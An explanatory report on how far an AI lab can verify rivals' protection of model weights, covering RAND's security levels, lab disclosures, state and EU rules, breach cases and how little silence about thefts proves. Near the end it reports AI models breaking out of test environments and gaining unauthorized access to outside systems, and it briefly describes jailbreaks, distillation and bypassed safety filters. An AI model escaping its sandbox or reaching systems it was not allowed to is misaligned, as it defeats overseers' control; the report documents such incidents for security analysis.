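# Can an AI lab verify how well its rivals protect their model weights, and what should that mean for its own releases?

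## What are model weights, and why does a rival's protection of them matter?

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. They set how strongly each part of the model's network acts on the next, and training consists of adjusting them repeatedly until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, while others, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have published weights for anyone to download. How well a company guards its private weights matters to its customers, its government and its competitors. A lab deciding whether to release a powerful model has reason to ask whether criminals or foreign states could get something just as good by stealing a rival's weights.

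### What a thief gets

Much of the vocabulary here comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research organization RAND (2024). The study concentrates on weights because the computing power, data and research that make a model expensive all go into producing that one object. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the finished model, by contrast, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at the time. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only that computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its network), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights themselves.

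A stolen weight file can be used immediately, unlike a stolen training method. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a training method can improve many future models, but only for someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it.

A stolen copy of a model also works without supervision. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards around a model that a company hosts itself. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, read users' requests and the model's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. Slower monitors review the traffic afterwards. When someone finds a way around the defenses, the company aims to reinforce them within days to weeks. Any host can also close the account of a customer who misuses the service. These safeguards run on computers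 that the host controls, so someone who steals the weights doesn't get them. The weights do contain the model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, but a thief can train it away.

A developer also cannot get stolen weights back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can recall every copy of weights once they are public. The same is true of a stolen file that the thief has copied. A company can change its passwords after a theft, but it has no way to change the weights on someone else's disk.

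Few leaks or thefts of model weights are publicly known. RAND counted at least one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked permanently: Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025, which is consistent with RAND's count only if leaks are not treated as thefts.

### Other ways for a model's abilities to get out

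A jailbreak is a way of writing prompts that gets a hosted model past its safeguards. The attacker gets answers but not the weights, and every request still passes through the machines of the developer, who can notice the pattern and block it. Anthropic reports that finding a jailbreak that works for all kinds of requests takes experts significant effort, and that some jailbreaks make the model noticeably less capable.

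Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The result copies some of the original's abilities without its weights, though the copier has to supply a model to train and the computing power to train it. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had run large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A rival's good weight security is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because others could copy some of its model's abilities even if the weights were perfectly protected.

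In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download and loses the same control as it would if the weights were stolen. But the developer chooses when to release, so it can first strip dangerous material from the training data, test how easily others can undo the safeguards, and keep the model private if the results are bad. Theft allows no such preparation, and a thief will probably want the best private model, which Bengio and colleagues estimate is up to a year ahead of the best open one.

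### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades protection in levels, according to the strongest attacker each level would probably stop. The table gives the size of operation that defines each attacker and a couple of the controls RAND lists for each level. Each level also includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Size of operation | Example controls |
|---|---|---|---|
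| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard; insider-threat program |
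| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; chips that keep weights encrypted while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

The limit on outgoing data shows how such a control works. Frontier weights run to terabytes. Over an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit per second, a two-terabyte file leaves the building in about four and a half hours. If the hardware passes no more than one megabyte per second, the same theft takes 23 days, and the security team has that long to notice. (The speeds are illustrative.)

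A security level is closer to a forecast than a measurement, because it depends on how a defender would fare against an attacker whose methods are partly secret. The definitions are therefore hedged. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones. RAND built the lists of controls from interviews with some thirty experts, and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It calls deciding whether a real system meets a level "challenging and even controversial". The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 controls would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

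Any single number on the scale is unreliable for two further reasons. First, one forgotten copy on a weaker server can leave the weights exposed even when a count of the controls in place looks excellent. Second, attackers try more than once. If a system has a 95 percent chance of defeating any one state operation, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year across all their targets.

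According to RAND, nobody could reach SL5, the top security level, in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. It is a first draft from a task force that includes security engineers from the leading labs. Money is part of the difficulty. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 needs government help because each extra layer of protection costs a firm much more than the last, while the benefit goes largely to society at large. If that is right, a lab should expect both its rivals and itself to fall short of SL5, even if they take security seriously.

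### How the form of release changes exposure

Weights can be stolen before a model is released. A lab that uses a model only internally still keeps its weights on training clusters and research systems, where some staff can access them. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

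Release means giving people outside the developer access to the model. A lab can let selected partners use the model on the lab's own servers, which adds few users and need not add copies of the file. General hosted access, through an app or a programming interface, brings more exposure. The model has to be online around the clock, often in several data centers, and each site holds a copy and employs people who look after it. The public can also query the model, which makes distillation possible. Some developers go further and let customers run the model on their own premises, so the safety of the weights depends largely on the customer's security. An open-weight release makes the file itself public, so guarding the original copy no longer achieves anything.

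Thieves also learn from a launch what the model can do, which makes its weights a more attractive target. Yet keeping quiet may help less than hoped, because the most valuable models may be the ones that labs keep for themselves. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as models begin to automate AI research, their value will come more from internal research than from paying customers, and that states will have strong reasons to steal them. The models a rival could lose to theft therefore include some that its competitors have never seen.

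### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, regardless of which other models exist. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to a baseline, which here is the set of rivals' models.

Suppose a criminal group has a 1 percent chance per year of carrying out a certain attack without an advanced model, and a 3 percent chance with one. The absolute risk of such a model is two percentage points, no matter what other labs have done. If the group can't get anything comparable, releasing the model adds the full two points. If the group is running a stolen copy of a rival's equally capable model, its chance is already 3 percent, so the marginal risk of the release is close to zero.

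The comparison assumes that the group is already running the rival's model. If nobody has stolen that model, the group stays at 1 percent, however badly the model is guarded. Weak security makes a theft more likely, and how far that should lower the estimate is a separate calculation. The marginal view can also mislead, as Bengio and colleagues point out, because small increases add up. If five labs in turn each add half a percentage point, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have added two and a half points.

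### Four ways a rival's security bears on a lab's choice

If a lab holds back a model that is very good at finding software flaws while a rival protects a comparable model at SL2, attackers may get the same capability anyway. Holding back then denies the model to honest users and may add little safety. This argument holds only if the rival's model is truly comparable, the theft is likely, and the thief is the kind of attacker the lab is worried about. An intelligence service that steals a model for its own use, for example, has not given it to amateurs who want to make a poison.

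If a rival's model weights are stolen, defenders may have less time to prepare. A lab can give selected partners early access to its own model so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers have a comparable one. This head start is more valuable the longer it lasts, and a theft at a rival could end it suddenly. That risk is a reason to give defenders access sooner, but not a sufficient reason to release the model to everyone.

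The lab may have made promises that refer to its rivals. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which are policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments on weight security in eleven of them. If a framework also makes the lab's own safeguards depend on what competitors do, the lab has to assess its rivals' security to apply its own policy. A lab that misjudges that security may relax protections that its policy still requires.

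Finally, the theft of a rival's model may alter the AI race. A state or company that acquires frontier weights skips years of spending, and if the model can do AI research, the thief may be able to build the next one too. Labs that see their lead shrink may speed up, or they may conclude that they are the next target and slow down to fix their defenses. It is hard to predict which. Competitors can also catch up without theft. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say that China's embrace of open-weight models is already closing its capability gap with the United States.

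Whether a lab can verify its rivals' weight security depends on what statements, incidents, audits and technical proof can show, and to whom. That evidence may not settle what the lab should do about its own releases. Some models pose so little risk that a lab could release them even if every rival's weights were perfectly secure. Others may be so dangerous that a lab should withhold them even after a rival's weights have been stolen. Knowledge of rivals' security can change the decision only for the models in between. Even for those, two labs with identical evidence could decide differently, because one considers a release's absolute risk and the other its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists.

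## What do developers claim about their weight security, and what must they publish?

A company can promise strong security for its model weights with little risk of being proved wrong, because readers can't check a general promise. A rival needs to know which attackers the defenses are meant to stop, which copies of the weights they protect, which sites and partners they cover, what date the description applies to, and what evidence supports it.

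### What makes a claim checkable

The most important detail in a security claim is which attackers it covers, because the same defenses can be excellent against criminals and poor against an intelligence service. A lab that fears bioterrorists needs to know whether a small group could steal a rival's model, while one that fears losing a technological lead to a foreign state needs to know whether that state could. A developer that refers only to "unauthorized access" doesn't tell either lab what it needs to know.

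The copies and sites matter because a thief needs only one of them. Suppose four data centers hold the same weights. Three of them each have a 1 percent chance of losing the file in a given year, and the fourth, which a partner runs, has a 10 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99³ × 0.90, or about 13 percent. A truthful account of the three good sites would leave out most of the danger. (The figures are invented.)

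The date of a security claim matters because security changes as companies add data centers and rewrite their policies. Anthropic, for example, put five versions of its safety policy into effect between February and July 2026. It also matters whether a company is describing what it does now or what it will do once a model reaches some threshold, since it may sincerely plan measures that it hasn't finished putting in place.

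A list of controls shows what a company has thought of, but not whether the controls cover every system or work. A report from hired attackers on how far they got would be much better evidence.

### Anthropic: a named list of attackers, with large exclusions

Anthropic calls its stronger set of safeguards AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. For the security half of the standard, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This covers hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programs that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

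The ASL-3 standard also does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, a term Anthropic defines by access rather than skill. It includes any insider who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Only insiders without such access are "basic" and therefore covered. Anthropic adopted this wording on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

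Despite the similar name, Anthropic's ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop an employee with access. Anthropic has defenses against these insiders but doesn't claim they are enough to stop them. An employee who wants to reach the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires.

Anthropic's reason for excluding state attackers has changed. In May 2025 the company expected further tests to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. By February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explained that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons may be true, but a rival learns more from the second because it admits a limit in Anthropic's defenses, while the first concerns what a thief would gain.

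The February report describes ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, a ban on unapproved software on staff devices, hourly logins for privileged accounts, and a rule that rejects stolen credentials used from outside approved networks. These measures are sensible, and some would make theft much harder, but the report gives almost no numbers. Anthropic publishes neither its limit on outgoing data nor the size of its files, so an outsider can't tell whether copying the weights would take hours or weeks.

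Outsiders also cannot tell how many exceptions there are to a developer's security controls. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it reported more than 100 new controls and said 5.2 percent of its staff worked in security or related areas. It called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do. Such exceptions are normal in a security program, but they mean that a listed control may not have applied everywhere.

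Anthropic is more open than one might expect about where its models run, and in February 2026 it listed the locations for each kind of model. Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, was available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own service, and versions for US national security customers ran on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. The May 2025 standard requires partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, insider protections and penetration tests, though outsiders have disputed whether the cloud providers fit within it. Anthropic doesn't publish a site-by-site assessment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models of their own and know how well they guard the machines that run Claude, so they have a better view of its security than other competitors do. Anthropic says outside evaluators use a programming interface and don't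 receive the weights.

The August 2026 Risk Report kept the same exclusions. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the report, Anthropic added that no frontier developer can yet stop the excluded attackers. Readers outside those companies cannot test this claim about rivals' security. Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder because it is adding computers at providers whose security varies, and because closing off other ways to copy a model's abilities makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

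The same report again lists ten controls, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them and didn't identify the six. Without other information, any given control has a 60 percent chance of carrying a hidden caveat. Some of the caveats may be trivial. Anthropic has good reasons not to tell thieves where the gaps are, but the redactions also hide them from a rival trying to estimate the chance of theft.

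Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each of these reports to describe the safeguards in place on a date no more than 30 days before publication, which makes the claims much easier to date than most. If Anthropic redacts anything, it must disclose that it has done so and try to give a brief reason. It should also track any noteworthy later departure from the practices described and report it, generally in the next report.

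Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers models that can automate AI research and the redactions are significant. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can ask for a review at other times, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that it hadn't done so for the August report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but finds that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

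thezvi describes an internal model in the August report, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and which Anthropic intends to keep for its own use. The policy requires a report to cover an internal model only if the company judges that it poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. A rival therefore can't assume that the reports cover every model whose weights are worth stealing.

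Anthropic's policy also includes a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which readers could mistake for claims about Anthropic's own security. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. In its own plan for such models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

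### OpenAI: controls without a named attacker

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers weight security in about two pages. OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, logs that access and inspects the physical sites. It screens staff and watches for unusual behavior. Models run in isolated environments that restrict outgoing data by default. Auditors and hired attackers check the controls, but the framework doesn't include their findings.

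OpenAI's framework doesn't specify a RAND security level or which outside attackers these measures should defeat, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI thinks it could stop a criminal syndicate, a state, or both. The framework has an entry for insider threats, but it doesn't distinguish employees who can access the weights from those who can't.

Some details do help a rival assess a developer's security. Weights that are encrypted in storage and in transit may still be readable while the model runs, and RAND's SL4 calls for chips that keep them encrypted even then. OpenAI's list doesn't include that protection, but OpenAI describes the list as non-exhaustive, so a rival can't conclude that the protection is missing.

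OpenAI also refers readers to its separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. The table compares only the security claims described above. "Not stated" means the company's document does not address the point.

| Test | Anthropic (Risk Reports, February and August 2026) | OpenAI (governance framework, May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers covered | Most non-state attackers; insiders without access to weight systems | Insiders, in general terms; outside attackers not stated |
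| Attackers excluded | States using novel attacks; insiders with access to weight systems | Not stated |
| Copies covered | Weights of models under ASL-3 | "Unreleased" weights |
| Sites and partners | Hosting services named; security of each not stated | Physical controls described; sites not stated |
| Date of description | July 15, 2026, for the August report | Not stated separately from the document |
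| Evidence | Ten controls, with caveats on six redacted; certificates | List of controls; certificates |

Anthropic's column has more in it, including more weaknesses. That doesn't show that its security is worse, or better.

### Other developers

METR counts eleven frameworks with weight-security commitments, but the commitments are of very different kinds. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, comes closest to a common measure because it uses RAND's security levels (SLs). It recommends SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations are for future thresholds, so a rival can't learn from them what level Google has reached.

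xAI's framework of August 2025 makes a claim about the present. The company stated that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. This is bolder than Google's recommendation, and it would be valuable if someone outside xAI had tested it.

In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft planned to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. It acknowledged that security practices still had to mature before they could protect critical-risk models. In a framework from the same month, Amazon promised measures against unauthorized access to the weights of any model that crossed a critical capability threshold. Meta promised in its framework to restrict high-risk models to a core research team and protect them against hacking and exfiltration (copying data out of a system).

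These documents all predate the 2026 models. They are evidence of what the companies intended in 2025, but a rival would need a later statement to know what the companies do now.

METR's list of twelve companies with published safety frameworks includes no Chinese companies. A company missing from the list may still have a good security program, or may have described one elsewhere. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their best models, so their weight security matters mainly for the models they keep private and for the months before they publish the others.

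### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model above a very high computing threshold. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that explains, among other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" presumably means weights the company hasn't published, so the weights of a model available only through a hosted service would still count.

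The law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't require companies to say which attackers they can stop, so they can comply with quite different amounts of detail. OpenAI uses its governance framework to comply, while Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which also covers how it protects weights.

SB 53 gives developers' published claims some legal force. A developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. That is about half a percent of what RAND says Google spent training Gemini Ultra, so embarrassment may deter a company more than the fine.

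A developer may redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Other information goes only to the state. As Anthropic summarizes the law, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and confidentially submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal models.

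Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign agency copied a model and secretly used it without injuring anyone, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under that provision. Rivals would most want to hear about this kind of theft, because the stolen model is in use and the public doesn't know.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Lawmakers amended the act to bring it close to California's, including on redactions and on what counts as an incident, so a theft without physical harm probably falls outside it too. (Illinois will add yearly outside audits from 2028.)

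The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

Companies that follow the Code must define a security goal that names the kinds of attackers their measures should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. OpenAI's public framework leaves this out. But the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can omit commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken their safeguards. The full framework goes to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI describes its governance framework as the public summary of a fuller document,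 so the regulator may well know which attackers OpenAI plans for while its competitors don't.

The Code is also stricter about theft, giving companies five days to send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of weights. Deaths and injuries have separate deadlines, which suggests that a theft can be reportable before anyone is harmed. The report still goes to the regulator, not the public.

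The Code's security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes some sense, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. It also means that a company's duty to guard a model can lapse when another company releases the weights of a more capable one.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Framework, including weight security | Safety framework | Summary, where necessary for managing systemic risk |
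| Regulator only | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | Incident reports | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
| Grounds for withholding | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Similar to SB 53 | Commercial sensitivity; effectiveness of safeguards |
| Must a developer report a theft that has done no harm? | No | Probably not | Yes, if the breach is serious |

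Developers that follow the same rules also describe their security in similar words. The headings in OpenAI's list of weight protections closely follow the Code's security appendix, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* gives developers sample wording based largely on the Code. As a result, two companies with very different security could publish nearly identical frameworks.

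US securities law requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The theft of a leading model could well qualify. The rule applies to Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but each company decides whether an incident is material, and the government can delay disclosure on national security grounds.

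### What a rival would know after reading all this

A rival could be fairly confident that Anthropic doesn't expect to stop a capable state that targets it. Companies have little reason to invent such weaknesses, so this admission is more credible than a claim of strong security would be. The rival would also know that Anthropic makes no promise about insiders with access to its weight systems, and that its latest detailed account describes its security in July 2026. On protection against criminals and other non-state groups, the rival would have a list of plausible controls and Anthropic's assertion that its protection is strong.

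A rival would know many of OpenAI's controls but not which outside attackers OpenAI thinks those controls can stop. It would know which RAND security levels Google DeepMind recommended in 2025 but would have to guess which level Google has reached. This information is not enough to rank OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A scoring system that deducted points for every admitted weakness would put Anthropic last for being candid and give every company a reason to publish less.

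A lab also wouldn't know whether a rival's weights had already been stolen. In California, a developer can lawfully keep a quiet theft from the public and the state's incident reporting system. In Europe, the AI Office might hear of the theft without telling competitors. To find out whether criminals or states already have a rival's model, a lab has to look beyond what the rival must publish.

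## What can an outsider infer from public evidence?

An outsider who can't inspect a company's defenses can still compare its promises with facts about its business, follow reports of breaches, and listen to people who have worked there. The most careful public attempt concerned Anthropic and the companies that host its models.

### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, among other attackers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) assumes that a company's weights are no safer than the companies that host them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude in many regions, so Habryka inferred that copies of the weights sit in many of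 their ordinary data centers.

If an executive at one of these companies ordered a team to take the weights, the team would have unlimited physical access to the building and could alter the access logs or quietly redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. Habryka argued that a competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine without much difficulty. Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centers would need to prevent this, and most of those measures weren't standard practice.

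Two exclusions in Anthropic's policy might have covered such an attack, but Habryka thought neither did. The policy excluded "insiders", which he thought readers would take to mean people who work for Anthropic. It also excluded state-level hacking groups, but a host wouldn't need their skills to get into its own building.

Habryka thought a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three hosts would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and thought an attempt would be a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He objected because Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers, whether or not they were motivated to attack.

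Some of these steps are stronger than others. If a cloud provider sells a model in a region, the weights are probably nearby, but a provider can also accept a request in one region and run the model in another. Anthropic's paper describes what full protection would take but doesn't show which measures the hosts already had. Habryka also suspected that Microsoft's data centers were less secure than the others, but he based this on reputation and said he wasn't confident of it.

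Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including on the clouds, without exception. He agreed that an exception would have been a violation, but said he couldn't discuss specific partners. Habryka then asked whether the hosts would be unable to extract the weights even if their executives wanted them to. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 policy change, which excluded "sophisticated" insiders, addressed the concern.

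Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the May change put such an attack outside the policy. He doubted that the hosts had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve a theft while AI was near its current level. His main worry about models of this kind was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he didn't think theft by a host added much to that risk. Still, he said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

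Habryka then estimated that the exclusion, as Karnofsky read it, covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights, and later explained that he had meant authorized access. This narrower reading excludes fewer people but brings back the original problem. A data-center manager who has keys to the building but no authorization to access the weights wouldn't count as an insider, so the promise should cover a theft by that manager. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, though he wasn't confident.

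Another participant defended the hosts by citing Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that Amazon staff cannot read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed Nitro and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such designs.

The exchange showed that Anthropic doesn't think its promise covers a theft ordered by a host's executives, which a rival couldn't have learned with confidence from the policy's wording. To tell whether a host could copy the weights, an outsider would still need to know whether the weights are ever readable on the host's machines, who holds the encryption keys, who can alter the logs, and how many people can physically reach the servers. Anthropic and its hosts know these things and have good reasons not to publish them.

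The May 2025 change came just before the first release under ASL-3, which suggests that Anthropic couldn't meet the earlier wording. But public evidence doesn't rule out that the company met it with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep.

### Stolen access, stolen secrets and stolen weights

A breach is more direct evidence about security than a promise, but most of the publicly known breaches at AI companies didn't involve weights.

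The best-known case of 2026 involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. Bloomberg reported on April 21 that members of a private online forum had been using it since the day it launched. One member was an Anthropic contractor (Fortune, 2026). The group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from the AI training startup Mercor. Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group hadn't used the model for hacking (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026). Anthropic said it had no evidence that the incident extended beyond a vendor's system (eWeek, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*).

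Anthropic's August Risk Report describes a similar incident, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software call a model. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took weights or customer data.

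The two accounts probably describe one event. Both involve the same model, the same month, a vendor's systems and at least one contractor, and two weeks is roughly the time between the launch in early April and Bloomberg's story. The outside tip may have been a reporter's question. The one difference is that the press described a guess about the model's location, based on leaked information, while Anthropic described a flaw that yielded a key. One intrusion could have involved both, but neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is connects Anthropic's account to Bloomberg's, so two separate intrusions remain possible. Either way, the intruders got access to a model running on computers they didn't control, and Anthropic could shut off that access. The distillation campaigns that eSecurity Planet described also depended on this kind of access.

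In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of AI companies. The hacker reportedly didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from the New York Times. The essay also lists two mistakes Anthropic made in March 2026. A misconfigured publishing system revealed Mythos Preview early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. That code was valuable to competitors, but it didn't contain the model.

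In the clearest insider case, a jury in early 2026 found Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, guilty of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit Chinese companies. In August a federal judge threw out part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the conviction for theft, calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

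The theft the judge described was feeble, but it worked, which is discouraging for anyone who relies on insider controls. Prosecutors said Ding had uploaded hundreds of files to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. But the files concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centers, and a few hundred documents are much easier to steal than terabytes of weights. The case is also weak evidence about Google's controls in 2026.

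None of these cases is a confirmed theft of frontier weights, and the International AI Safety Report had found no such theft up to December 2025. The two known leaks, of models from Meta and Mistral, began with people the companies had given the weights to. Meta had shared Llama with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer.

The number of known incidents is a poor basis for ranking companies. Anthropic appears often in the 2026 record partly because it publishes reports on its own failures, and The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards. thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in Anthropic's August report, and considered the report moderately good news, assuming Anthropic hadn't left out the worst.

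### How little silence proves

If there has been no news of a theft at a rival, a lab might conclude that nobody has stolen the rival's weights. The arithmetic gives this little support. Suppose the lab starts with a 20 percent estimate that a theft has happened. The rival would notice a theft 30 percent of the time, and would then disclose it half the time. Only 0.30 × 0.50, or 15 percent, of thefts would become public, and the other 85 percent would leave silence. If there had been no theft, there would be silence too. After hearing nothing, the lab's estimate should be

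(0.20 × 0.85) ÷ (0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.17 ÷ 0.97, or about 17.5 percent.

The silence has lowered the estimate by 2.5 percentage points. The table shows the result under other assumptions, all starting from 20 percent.

| Chance the rival notices a theft | Chance it then discloses the theft | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 19.7% |
| 30% | 50% | 17.5% |
| 30% | 100% | 14.9% |
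| 90% | 90% | 4.5% |

A lack of reported thefts is reassuring only if companies are likely both to notice a theft and to disclose it. A law that forced them to disclose every theft they noticed would therefore help only modestly if they noticed few.

Nobody knows the real figures, but some recent events suggest that detection is unreliable. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. That search missed some transcripts, and a later assessment (Anthropic, 2026) described a fourth incident, from January. It went unnoticed in Anthropic's own records for about seven months, until staff found it in August while gathering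 transcripts for the evaluator METR. thezvi asks whether a company that missed this would notice something worse.

The August Risk Report also discloses that, for eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for some 50,000 people who rated or tested Claude through outside vendors. The same setting that disabled the filters disabled the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

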